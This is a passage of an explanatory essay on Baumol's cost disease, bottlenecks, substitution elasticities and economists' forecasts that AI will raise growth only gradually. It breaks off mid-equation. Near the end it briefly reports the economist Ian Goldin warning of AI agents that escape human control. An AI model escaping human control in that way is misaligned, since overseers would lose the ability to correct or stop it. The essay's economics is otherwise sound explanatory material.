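# Baumol's cost disease, bottlenecks and the case for expecting gradual change from AI

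## What Baumol's cost disease is and how a scarce task limits output

Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of some activities to grow more expensive relative to everything else, because their productivity rises slowly while their workers' wages rise with wages in the rest of the economy. Teaching, nursing and live music are standard examples. Such activities usually also take a growing share of total spending. The disease is named after the American economist William Baumol, who developed the idea in the 1960s, first with William Bowen and then alone.

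The idea now also appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. Many economists and commentators expect AI to change the economy gradually, however capable it becomes, because production also needs tasks and inputs that AI does not improve, and a shortage of those limits total output. Some of them, or their readers, conclude from this that AI is less dangerous than alarmed forecasters believe. The economics is fairly simple, and much of the disagreement is about the size of one or two quantities.

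### The string quartet and the two-sector model

Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, traced the cost pressures on theatre, opera, music and dance to the technology of performance. Output per hour of work in the economy as a whole had risen by roughly 2 percent a year for half a century, but in live performance it could hardly rise at all. In a passage quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, they point out that a 45-minute Schubert quartet takes about three hours of labour (four players, three quarters of an hour each) and that nobody has found a way to cut this by much. The players' pay still has to rise, because a quartet competes for people with every other employer, and other employers can pay more each decade as their workers produce more. The cost of a concert therefore rises even though the concert itself stays the same.

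Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned this into a model of a whole economy with two sectors, in which labour is the only cost. In the slow sector, output per hour of work is a constant, a, so total output is Y₁ = aL₁, where L₁ is the labour employed there. In the fast sector, output per hour starts at b and grows at a steady rate r, so total output at time t is Y₂ = bL₂eʳᵗ. Hourly wages are the same in both sectors because workers can move between them, and wages rise in step with productivity in the fast sector.

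The cost of a unit is the wage divided by output per hour. In the fast sector, both grow at rate r, so unit cost stays flat. Only the wage grows in the slow sector, so unit cost there rises without limit. If wages and fast-sector productivity both rise 2 percent a year, a unit of the slow sector's output costs 2 percent more each year. The ratio of the slow sector's unit cost to the fast sector's is beʳᵗ/a. This ratio doesn't depend on the wage, so the slow sector becomes relatively more expensive whether or not wages keep up with productivity.

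If buyers always split their spending between the two goods in the same proportions, the slow sector's output shrinks toward nothing relative to the fast sector's. Baumol thought roughly this had happened to hand-worked furniture and stately houses. If buyers, or a government paying subsidies, instead keep the two outputs in a fixed ratio, workers have to move to the slow sector, because the fast sector needs fewer and fewer people to maintain that ratio. The slow sector ends up with nearly the whole workforce. The economy's growth rate is r/(1 + Keʳᵗ), where K is the number of slow-sector workers per fast-sector worker at the start, so growth falls toward zero over time.

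People often leave out the condition in this last step when they retell the argument. A fixed ratio of outputs is enough to make growth fall toward zero. It is also enough if buyers cut back on the good with slow productivity growth by proportionally less than its relative price rises. But if they always divide their spending in the same proportions, workers don't move between sectors and growth doesn't fade. Baumol thought demand for higher education and retailing would hold up well enough for both to absorb a growing share of resources. He also used the model to explain why city budgets, which pay mostly for teachers, police and hospitals, kept rising whether or not the mayor was honest.

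Baumol also qualified his account of which activities have slow productivity growth. He wrote that the difference between the sectors was a matter of degree, and that the mass media had already created close substitutes for live performance, with spectacular gains in productivity. He also wrote that class sizes could not grow past some limit without "a complete revolution in our approach to teaching". Whether an activity's productivity grows slowly therefore depends on how it is done, which sometimes changes.

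### A worked example with 100 workers

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and makes two goods that people must use in equal amounts, like left and right shoes. At first, each worker can make one unit of either good a day, so 50 workers make each good and the economy produces 50 pairs a day.

Now a new machine raises productivity in one of the goods tenfold. If nobody changes jobs, the economy makes 500 units of the fast good but still only 50 of the slow good, so it still has only 50 pairs. If workers move, it can make about 91 pairs, with about nine people making 91 units of the fast good and the other 91 making one unit each of the slow good.

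| Daily output per worker, fast good | Workers on fast good | Workers on slow good | Pairs | Price of slow good, in units of fast good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| no limit | near 0 | near 100 | just under 100 | no limit |

If g is output per worker in the fast good, the number of pairs is 100g/(1 + g), which is always below 100. The first tenfold improvement raises output by 82 percent, the second raises it by 9 percent, and all further progress can add only 1 percent more. Economists call this a level gain, meaning a one-time rise in output rather than a lasting rise in its growth rate. If the fast good instead improves by a steady 2 percent a year, the economy initially grows at 1 percent a year under Baumol's formula (with K equal to 1). After about 115 years, when the first tenfold improvement is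 complete, growth is below 0.2 percent.

The ceiling is twice the starting output because half of the workers made the slow good at the start. If only ten of the hundred had made it, the ceiling would have been ten times the starting output. A limit on output can therefore allow anything from a modest gain to an enormous one, depending on how large the unimproved part of the economy is.

Raising productivity in the slow good also raises the ceiling on output. Once productivity in the fast good has risen a hundredfold, doubling it again increases output only from 99.0 pairs to 99.5, while doubling productivity in the slow good increases output to 196. The slow good is a bottleneck, meaning that production needs it and it is scarce enough to limit total output. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call it a weak link. The same arithmetic applies if the two goods are two tasks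 within one job, such as drafting contracts and checking them.

### The elasticity of substitution

Shoes are an extreme case, since a surplus of left shoes does nothing to make up for a shortage of right ones. Most goods and tasks give a little. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Oulton (1999), in *Must the growth rate decline?*, uses the standard formal definition, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent:

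σ = −d log(X₁/X₂) / d log(p₁/p₂)

If taxis become 1 percent dearer relative to buses and people cut their taxi rides by 2 percent relative to their bus rides, σ is 2. The usual way to build this into a model is the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αX₁^ρ + (1 − α)X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, X₁ and X₂ are the quantities of the two inputs, and α is the weight on X₁. The table gives output as X₁ grows, with equal weights and X₂ fixed at 1. Output starts at 1 in every row.

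| σ | Output when X₁ = 10 | Output when X₁ = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shoes) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

When σ is below 1, the exponent ρ is negative, and the term containing X₁ shrinks toward zero as X₁ grows. Output then approaches a fixed multiple of X₂, so the scarce input sets a ceiling. Each input is also essential, meaning that output is zero without it. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes X₁^α · X₂^(1−α). Both inputs are still essential, but output has no ceiling. It grows less than proportionally with either input, so if α is 1/2, a hundredfold increase in one input gives a tenfold increase in output. When σ is above 1, the economy could produce without the second input.

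σ also determines which way spending and workers move. When the slow good becomes more expensive, buyers purchase relatively less of it. If σ is below 1, they cut back by proportionally less than the price has risen, so the good takes a growing share of their spending, and workers follow the spending. That share stays constant when σ is exactly 1 and shrinks when σ is above 1. Oulton shows that in a competitive economy where every good goes straight to consumers, overall productivity growth is the average of growth in the sectors, weighted by their shares of spending. Growth therefore slows when σ is below 1, holds steady at 1 and speeds up above 1.

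According to a VoxEU account of Baumol's work, activities with slow productivity growth either dwindle, as domestic service did, or keep getting more expensive, as education and health care have. These outcomes correspond roughly to σ above 1 and σ below 1, respectively, though rising incomes also change what people want to buy.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, can describe how shoppers choose between goods, such as restaurant meals and televisions, or how a producer combines tasks, such as diagnosis and bedside care in a hospital. We can learn little about the second elasticity from an estimate of the first.

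### Kremer's O-ring model

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, arrives at a related conclusion by way of mistakes. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather at launch made one kind of component, the O-ring seals, malfunction. Kremer models production as a chain of n tasks and gives each worker a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's part in it. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product completely, or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value. Expected output is

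E(y) = k^α · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · nB

where k is capital, α here is a measure of how much capital contributes, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when every task goes perfectly.

Because the qualities multiply, small flaws compound. Ten tasks, each with a quality of 0.95, yield about 60 percent of the product's full value. If machines perfect nine of them, the product keeps 95 percent. But if the tenth task has a quality of 0.5, the product cannot exceed half its full value. Adding people does not help either, because Kremer assumes that several less skilled workers cannot replace one skilled worker within a chain.

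Multiplication also makes improving one task more valuable when the others go well. Raising the tenth task from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 10 percentage points of full value if the other nine are perfect, and about 6 if each is at 0.95. Kremer uses this to explain why firms with skilled staff bid the most for additional skilled staff, and how modest differences in skill could produce very large differences in income between countries. Likewise, a person who keeps the one task that machines cannot do may become more valuable as the machines improve. Empiricrafting's *Weak links, strong predictions* uses the model to explain why exposure to AI could raise wages.

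This limit differs from the one in the shoe example. It caps the value of each product, because no task can be done better than perfectly. In Kremer's model, firms can copy the whole chain as often as they like, so the number of products depends on how many workers and how much capital there are.

### Cost disease, bottlenecks and slow adoption

People who cite Baumol often treat as one three claims that need different evidence. Cost disease concerns prices and shares of spending, while a bottleneck is a limit on quantity. Slow adoption means that firms take years to buy a technology, install it and reorganise around it. In the 100-worker economy, the rise in the slow good's price from 1 to 10 is cost disease, and the limit of 100 pairs is the bottleneck. If it took twenty years for 41 workers to change jobs after the machine's invention, that would be slow adoption.

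Any of these can occur without the others. When σ equals 1, the slow good becomes more expensive indefinitely, but output has no ceiling. A fixed supply of some mineral can limit output regardless of what happens to wages. Slow adoption delays a gain without changing its eventual size, and it can hold up a technology that faces no bottleneck.

The evidence for rising relative prices is good. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* charts American prices from 1990 to 2020 and shows health care, education and childcare rising much faster than consumer prices in general, while clothing, food and televisions became relatively cheaper. But the chart is weak evidence of a bottleneck, because in Baumol's model the relative price of the slow good rises at the same rate whatever σ is. We therefore cannot infer from prices alone whether output has a ceiling.

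Everyone can still grow richer under cost disease. In the 100-worker economy, output per head rises from 0.5 pairs to 0.91. A day's wage buys as much of the slow good as before and ten times as much of the fast one. According to NZ Herald, the world economy has grown at least a hundredfold since Haydn's time, even though his *Emperor Quartet* still takes four musicians between 25 and 30 minutes to play.

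Whether everyone actually gains depends on how incomes are distributed. The price of an hour of nursing rises with wages across the economy, so a household whose own pay lags behind can afford less nursing than before. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* emphasizes this point and quotes Baumol's later view that the disease "disproportionally affects the poor".

### Oulton's objection

Oulton, an economist at the Bank of England, found a gap in the argument that growth must slow. He compares two economies. One makes cars and haircuts, and consumers buy both. Productivity rises in cars and stands still in haircuts, workers drift into hairdressing, and growth fades as Baumol predicted. The other makes cars and business services, and the only customers for business services are the car makers. What consumers get out of this economy is cars. If s is the share of workers in business services, productivity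 in the whole economy grows at

(growth in car making) + s × (growth in business services)

Moving workers into services raises s, which raises the total, even if services improve far more slowly than car making. This is because an improving car industry gets more out of everything it uses, including the services it buys, so slow progress in services adds to fast progress in cars.

Baumol accepted this, saying of Oulton in a 2001 interview, "He's absolutely right" (quoted in Hartwig and Krämer, 2017, *The Growth Disease at 50*). Baumol imagined final products improving by 10 percent a year and the inputs to them by 2 percent. As workers move into making the inputs, they benefit from both rates instead of the 10 percent alone.

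The result requires productivity in the supplying industry to be rising, if only slowly. It also requires workers to move into that industry, which in Oulton's model happens only if σ between labour and bought-in services exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, workers move the other way, and growth falls to the car industry's own rate but no lower.

Oulton also assumes that progress in car making raises the productivity of every input equally, and this assumption matters more for the AI debate. If progress reached only the car workers' own tasks, with σ below 1 and no productivity growth in services, services would cap output just as the slow good does in the 100-worker economy. Oulton's objection refutes the general claim that a growing slow sector must reduce growth, but bottlenecks remain wherever improvement is confined to particular tasks.

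The available data fit the objection poorly. Hartwig and Krämer examined growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. They covered France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, over periods that begin between 1970 and 1991 and end in 2006 or 2007. Business services had gained weight in all six countries, as Oulton expected, but their measured TFP was falling in every one. Shifts between industries lowered overall TFP growth in each country, by between 0.04 percentage points in Germany and 0.58 in Britain, with a reduction of 0.46 in the United States.

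Oulton replies that falling TFP in business services is implausible, since it suggests that firms are forgetting how to do their jobs, and that poor measurement is a more likely explanation. The choice of data matters. For Britain between 1979 and 1995, the shift between industries added 0.09 percentage points to growth in his figures but subtracted 0.33 in the newer data. Hartwig and Krämer tried his correction, which assumes that business services improve at the market economy's average rate. The effect turned positive in France, Germany and Japan but stayed negative in Italy, Britain and the United States. The shift into services therefore probably slows growth in some large economies, though the size of the drag is uncertain and much of it comes from the shrinking weight of manufacturing and farming.

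People still dispute how fast AI will change the economy and what slow change would imply about its dangers. Change will be slow if machines remain unable to do some essential tasks and σ between tasks is well below 1, but growth can accelerate if machines come to do every task, as the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed when they applied Baumol's reasoning to automation. Baumol's model describes prices, employment and output, but not catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Anyone who infers safety from slow growth therefore needs a further argument.

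## The case for gradual change, as economists and commentators make it

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is optimistic about AI as a technology but expects it to add only about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. Many economists and commentators hold some version of both views. Besides cost disease and bottlenecks, they point out that earlier technologies spread slowly, that growth has been steady, and that people may not want much more of whatever AI makes cheap.

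### Cowen's argument

Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, starts from cost disease. A large part of American output already comes from government or government-subsidised sectors, and Cowen doubts that these will adopt AI quickly or use it well. As AI makes other sectors more efficient, the slow ones make up a larger share of total output.

This point mixes cost disease with slow adoption. A string quartet needs four players whatever anyone decides, but a university that ignores AI could adopt it later, or lose students to a rival that uses it. So this part of the case depends on how long institutions can go without adopting AI.

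Cowen then argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI improves. If AI produces good drug ideas ten times faster, the supply of new medicines comes to depend on how quickly regulators approve them. He also mentions energy, slow adopters and employees who hate AI. He made the argument more generally in a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel. If production uses five inputs and one of them, intelligence, suddenly becomes much more plentiful, the other four constrain output more tightly. An extra unit of any of those four is then worth more than before, and an extra unit of intelligence is worth less. Cowen regards cost disease as one instance of this. He told *The Economist* that the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025).

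But output can grow quickly even as the marginal value of intelligence falls. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1 and intelligence has half the weight in production, a hundredfold increase in intelligence cuts the value of one more unit to a tenth of what it was, but raises output tenfold. Cowen's argument holds only if σ is clearly below 1 or intelligence has a small weight in production, and he doesn't estimate either.

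He also cites Kremer's O-ring model, which he takes to mean that in some settings the worst performer sets overall productivity. His example is basketball, where the player facing the weakest defender can keep taking open shots. Cowen expects that when people and AI work together, the human will soon be the weakest performer, so most of a better model's extra intelligence will be wasted. His reading is stricter than Kremer's own formula, in which doing the machines' tasks better keeps raising the product's value until those tasks are done perfectly, even if the human remains the weakest performer.

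He also cites wages as evidence, since people with higher IQs earn only modestly more. He considers the objection that this may not hold for superhuman machines, and answers that the O-ring logic still applies, except in specialised calculations where the machine does not need to work with people. That exception could become large if AI systems learn to carry out whole projects alone.

The historical evidence in the post is that new technologies usually spread more slowly than sophisticated observers expect. Electricity arguably took up to forty years, though Cowen thinks AI will spread faster. Rinehart (2024) gives similar cases in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*. American farmers in the Corn Belt adopted the tractor some twenty years after those in the Wheat Belt, and automatic machines took nearly a century to replace hand-operated telephone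 switchboards.

Cowen also points out that growth in North America has seldom strayed far from 2 percent a year, through wars, depressions and changes of technology. He admits that he cannot explain this well. The pattern is a reason to distrust forecasts far from 2 percent, but without an explanation for it, we know little about what would end it. Patel pressed him on this, asking what he would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who heard a forecast of modern growth and objected that there would be bottlenecks. Cowen replied that he and the farmer would agree it would take a long time. They would have been right for more than three thousand years, but growth did eventually accelerate.

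Cowen calls his half-point figure "very much a guess". It does not come from a model, and he writes that the standard growth models cannot give reliable answers about AI. He adds that compounding would make the world very different within a few decades. Most of that difference would come from ordinary growth, though, since growing at 2.5 percent a year instead of 2 raises output after thirty years by about 16 percent.

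Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected to the podcast version of the argument. He accused Cowen of a "Lump of Intelligence fallacy", named after the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has only a fixed amount of work to do. Mowshowitz argued that Cowen treats added intelligence as if it would soon stop mattering, whereas people would keep finding uses for it. He could make sense of the half-point estimate only by assuming that AI progress fizzles out.

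Cowen writes that none of his views rest on pessimism about what AI models will be able to do, which rules out that reading. His argument also doesn't require a fixed demand for intelligence, because a declining value is enough if σ is low. But the objection does expose an assumption in the five-input example, which is that the other four inputs stay as scarce as they were. Intelligence might be used to get more of them or to find ways of doing without them. Cowen would have to reply that this would also be slow.

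### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) concede more to the technologists than Cowen does, since they believe that AI capabilities are already exploding and will continue to do so. They still call growth above 10 percent a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They disagree with, among others, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

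They first ask how much richer people will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate. If someone expects output to be M times today's level after 15 years, the implied annual growth rate is M^(1/15) − 1. Doubling gives 4.7 percent and a tenfold rise gives 16.6 percent.

| Annual growth | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 |
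| 10% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 51 | about 2,600 |

Growth would also take time to speed up. If an economy grows at 2 percent for five years, it has to grow at about 6 percent for the next ten to double by year 15. Moll and Imas suspect that most people would name much lower growth rates if they first thought about how much richer they expect people to become. That is probably true, and it is a useful check on anyone who mentions 15 percent casually. It is a weaker objection to someone who has done the calculation and does expect people to be ten times richer.

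They do not claim that economic theory forbids explosive growth. A textbook growth model can produce it, because once machines replace labour, the supply of workers no longer limits output and adding more capital no longer brings diminishing returns. Their case is that such a model makes assumptions which all have to hold in practice:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
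- Someone is able to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and development, so that technology itself improves explosively.

Baumol's reasoning applies to the assumption about spending, which fails if people shift their money toward things that still require human workers or scarce physical inputs.

The more closely the list's items are related, the less the list lowers the odds. Five independent conditions, each 80 percent likely, would all hold only 33 percent of the time. But if one underlying fact, such as AI that can do nearly any job, would make most of them true together, the joint probability could be close to 80 percent. Explosive growth also may not need every item. Moll and Imas explain the textbook result by machines replacing labour in production, and it isn't obvious that research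 must be automated too.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a related bet that Moll has also made, this time without Imas. Moll stakes $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, while Andrew Ho stakes $200,000 on Moll's side against $25,000 each from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per head in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level recorded a year or more earlier. Because growth is measured from the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession does not count.

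At these odds, Moll's side gains on average if the chance of such a year is below 20 percent, so accepting the bet is consistent with thinking it "extremely unlikely", but also with giving it a 15 percent chance. Because the threshold is 15 percent growth, Moll would still win if growth peaked at 12 percent, even though that would contradict the essay. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, sides with Moll but regards the disagreement as genuine on both sides.

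Moll and Imas expect much faster growth than Cowen does. In their baseline, incomes roughly double in 15 years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent annual growth. Both positions count as "gradual" only because some of their opponents expect growth of 30 percent or more a year.

### How the argument travels

The fullest early version of this argument for general readers is *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023), by Arjun Ramani, a journalist at *The Economist*, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind. They imagine an economy that produces think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size, much as the 100-worker economy did. They note that the exact figure depends on how demand responds to prices and incomes.

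They add that the hurdles are harder to overcome in combination. AI would have to get past difficulties with robotics, missing data, unwritten know-how, regulation and people's preference for dealing with people, and clearing most of these might not be enough. They also argue that if investors expected to be much richer soon, they would have less reason to save, and real interest rates would rise, but long-term rates were low in 2023. Cowen makes a similar argument about market prices in general, though these prices only reflect what investors believe, and investors could be wrong.

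Some of the technical hurdles Ramani and Wang described have proved less of an obstacle than they suggested. They cited an estimate that using ten times more computing power would take hundreds of billions of dollars of further hardware, and a judgment that this was impractical. Three years later, companies are spending $2.4 trillion on the AI buildout, according to the Oxford economist Ian Goldin in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026). Ramani and Wang's economic argument does not depend on their technical one, but they use both to conclude that an uncontrollable AI would have to overcome the same hurdles as an economic transformation, and so that existential threats deserve less attention than present harms.

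Luis Garicano, an economist who calls himself an AI optimist, applies the argument to Europe in Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?*. He expects AI to raise productivity substantially but finds Epoch AI's forecast that growth may exceed 20 percent once AI does 30 percent of tasks excessively optimistic. Europe has large sectors that AI may improve least: tourism makes up between a tenth and a fifth of the economy in Spain, Italy and Greece, and governments employ about 20 percent of European workers. Garicano also argues that societies create some bottlenecks deliberately. European rules keep two pilots in the cockpit and require people to supervise trading algorithms, so those activities can go no faster than the people in charge of them. Places with other rules could move faster, and he warns that they may capture the benefits instead, so Europe's rules are weak evidence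 about global growth.

Garicano also observed that people use perhaps 100 times as much light as in 1800, but would have to use 40,000 times as much for light's share of the economy to have stayed the same. Cowen linked to this, Arnold Kling discussed it in a column, and New Savanna's *AI and economic growth* (2025) reposted the column. Kling disliked the example because light did not become cheap through the sudden arrival of a general-purpose technology, but he accepted the point about demand. If falling prices alone explained the extra light, a 1 percent fall in price would have raised use by about 0.43 percent. People have also become richer since 1800, so the true response to price is probably weaker. When a 1 percent fall in price raises use by less than 1 percent, total spending on the good falls.

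Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, bases her case mainly on demand in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the work needed to pay for an hour of reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Modern economies could not run without electricity, yet generating it accounts for only about 2 percent of British GDP. Coyle expects that if artificial general intelligence arrives, cognitive work will become cheap and the technology's share of the economy will shrink in the same way, with value moving toward human relationships. Once that share is small, further improvements in the technology add little to growth, but the earlier gains can still be large, as they were with electricity.

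Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, sees checking as the bottleneck. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he describes a "verification tax", meaning that the time someone spends making sure a draft is right must be subtracted from the time AI saves in producing it. Suppose a lawyer takes eight hours to write a brief and two to check it. If AI writes the brief instantly and checking still takes two hours, she works five times as fast. If checking now takes six hours, because she has to reconstruct reasoning that isn't hers, she works only 1.7 times as fast.

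Frey compares two experiments. An AI assistant made customer support workers about 14 percent more productive on average, in standardised work whose results are easy to judge. Experienced programmers working on their own code were about 19 percent slower when they used AI tools. Both experiments used older tools, and the second was a trial in early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how large the tax is now. Frey's mechanism would still apply with better tools as long as someone is accountable for the result. The tax would fall if AI became reliable enough that people stopped checking its work, or if other software could do the checking.

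### Goldin's sum

Manufacturing, law and banking together make up roughly 20 percent of the American and British economies. Goldin writes that even if AI doubles productivity in all of them, total output rises by only 20 percent.

The arithmetic is right if nobody changes jobs and we value the extra output at the old prices, since 80 + 2 × 20 = 120. But people may not want twice as many legal services and bank products. If workers can move and labour is the only cost, the gain depends on σ between the improved sectors and the rest:

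| σ | A fifth of the economy doubles its productivity | A fifth becomes ten times as productive | Half doubles its productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +11% | +22% | +33% |
| 0.5 | +13% | +34% | +37% |
| 1 | +15% | +58% | +41% |
| 2 | +20% | +180% | +50% |

Goldin's figure is therefore too high for a doubling of productivity in a fifth of the economy, unless σ is 2 or more. His inputs matter more than this correction. He doesn't explain in the article why productivity should double and then stop rising. He also reports his own research group's estimate that up to half of all jobs in Britain and the United States are vulnerable to automation, which is hard to reconcile with AI improving only a fifth of the economy, even though a vulnerable job need not become twice as productive.

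Even a 20 percent increase is large. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year and nearly double the current American growth rate. Goldin expects other factors to slow growth, including higher energy costs, more spending on elderly care and an eventual crash in AI investments.

### The forecasts side by side

The economist Daron Acemoglu arrives at the best-known low forecast by similar multiplication. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lays out the steps. Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one task raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the size of the improvement times the task's cost share. He assumes that 20 percent of American tasks are exposed to AI and expects firms to automate 23 percent of those profitably within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. The average saving on labour in these tasks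 is 27 percent. Since labour is a little over half of total cost, TFP rises by at most 0.71 percent over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowers the total to 0.53 percent because some of the tasks will be harder for AI to learn than those in the early experiments.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied with the same formula but their own reading of the evidence for each number in it. Their median estimate was 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's, so the formula can evidently produce very different estimates. They also made a historical comparison, which gave 0.8 points if AI resembles the American digital boom around 2000 and 1.3 if it resembles electricity in 1920s Europe. As Acemoglu applies it, the formula also has a low upper limit. If firms automated every task at a 27 percent labour saving, TFP would rise by about 15 percent in a decade. People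 who forecast explosive growth expect machines to do the work at a tiny fraction of its present cost and to speed up innovation as well.

Surveys of economists give results close to Cowen's guess. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual GDP growth of 2.5 percent, compared with a typical medium-run baseline of 2 percent.

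The table includes several forecasts that Cunningham collected, from Goldman Sachs, the OECD, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and Epoch AI. It also includes figures from Cowen, from Moll and Imas, and from this survey, as well as three Anthropic scenarios that Coyle quotes. A plus sign marks growth on top of what would happen anyway, and the other figures are total growth rates.

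| Date | Forecaster | Percent or points a year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Goldman Sachs | +1.5 | US labour productivity, for ten years after wide adoption |
| March 2024 | Korinek and Suh | about 18 | Output, if machines can do every task within 20 years |
| April 2024 | Acemoglu | +0.07 | US TFP over ten years |
| June 2024 | Aghion and Bunel | +0.68 to 1.3 | Productivity over ten years |
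| December 2024 | OECD | +0.25 to 0.6 | US TFP over ten years |
| February 2025 | Cowen | +0.5 | Economic growth, no end date |
| March 2025 | Epoch AI | 30 | World output by 2035, under a model's default settings |
| September 2025 | Penn Wharton | +0.15 | US productivity and GDP to 2035 |
| 2026 | Karger and colleagues | 2.5 | US GDP, median survey answer |
| 2026 | Anthropic | 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 | GDP in "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" scenarios |
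| September 2026 | Moll and Imas | 4 to 5 | Baseline for the next 10 to 15 years |

These figures measure different things, and several are not predictions. Moll and Imas say they are not making a forecast, and Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch AI's model, does not expect 30 percent growth in the United States within ten years. Harford (2025) notes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that an economy growing at 7 percent a year doubles every decade. Only the figures for Korinek and Suh, Epoch AI and Anthropic's extreme scenario exceed 7 percent, and the first two come from simulations in which machines take over most or all tasks.

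### Who expects modest AI

Low forecasts can come from low expectations of AI or from low expectations of what powerful AI would do to the economy. Acemoglu's estimate is low for the first reason, since he assumes that firms will automate under 5 percent of tasks in ten years. Ramani and Wang also expected AI to face major technical obstacles, but they thought growth would disappoint even without them.

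Cowen, Moll and Imas expect powerful AI with moderate growth. So does Rinehart, who expects artificial general intelligence in his lifetime but thinks businesses will need decades to reorganise around it. Conversable Economist (2026) similarly concludes from Charles Jones's work that AI may advance rapidly while its effect on total growth looks modest for as long as a couple of decades. Coyle intends the argument to hold even if general intelligence becomes abundant. Garicano expects a real technological revolution and mainly doubts Europe's ability to use it.

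Frey and Goldin are harder to place. Frey denies that the technology is weak, but the verification tax he describes is large only while AI makes plausible mistakes that people have to catch. Goldin sees economic benefits from AI in only a few sectors, but he also warns of AI-engineered pandemics and AI agents that escape human control, so he clearly does not treat slow growth as a sign of safety.

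Better AI models are therefore much stronger evidence against some of these authors than against others. A system that could do most office work would refute Acemoglu's assumption about tasks, while Cowen could say that he expected it. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that only the AI specialists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected growth above 4 percent in a scenario where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps start from different beliefs about how the world changes, and that their views of AI may matter less. Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, thinks aggregate growth is mostly a distraction, because AI could transform large sectors and raise living standards a great deal while cost disease keeps overall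 growth low.

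## A growth model in which the scarcest tasks set the pace

Cowen's half a percentage point is a guess, and few of the other writers who expect gradual change give a value for σ. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a growth model around σ, fit the model to American data since 1950 and use it to simulate future growth. In their simulations, growth speeds up for at least the next fifty years, but it reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation.

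Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes the puzzle behind this work. The steady 2 percent annual growth in American income per person that Cowen cites goes back 150 years and has made people about twenty times richer. On Jones's chart, where equal vertical distances represent equal percentage changes, the line is close to straight. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived during that period, but none visibly changed the line's slope. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is obviously not 100 million times as productive.

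The chart may mean that big technologies don't change the growth rate. It could also mean that growth would have slowed without them, and that AI is the next invention that will keep it at 2 percent for a while longer. Jones calls this second reading pessimistic but possible. He and Tonetti built a model to explain how machines could improve so much while the growth rate stayed the same, and what would have to happen for it to change.

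### When a machine takes over a task

Production in the model consists of a fixed range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. Output is

Y = Z · [∫ αᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

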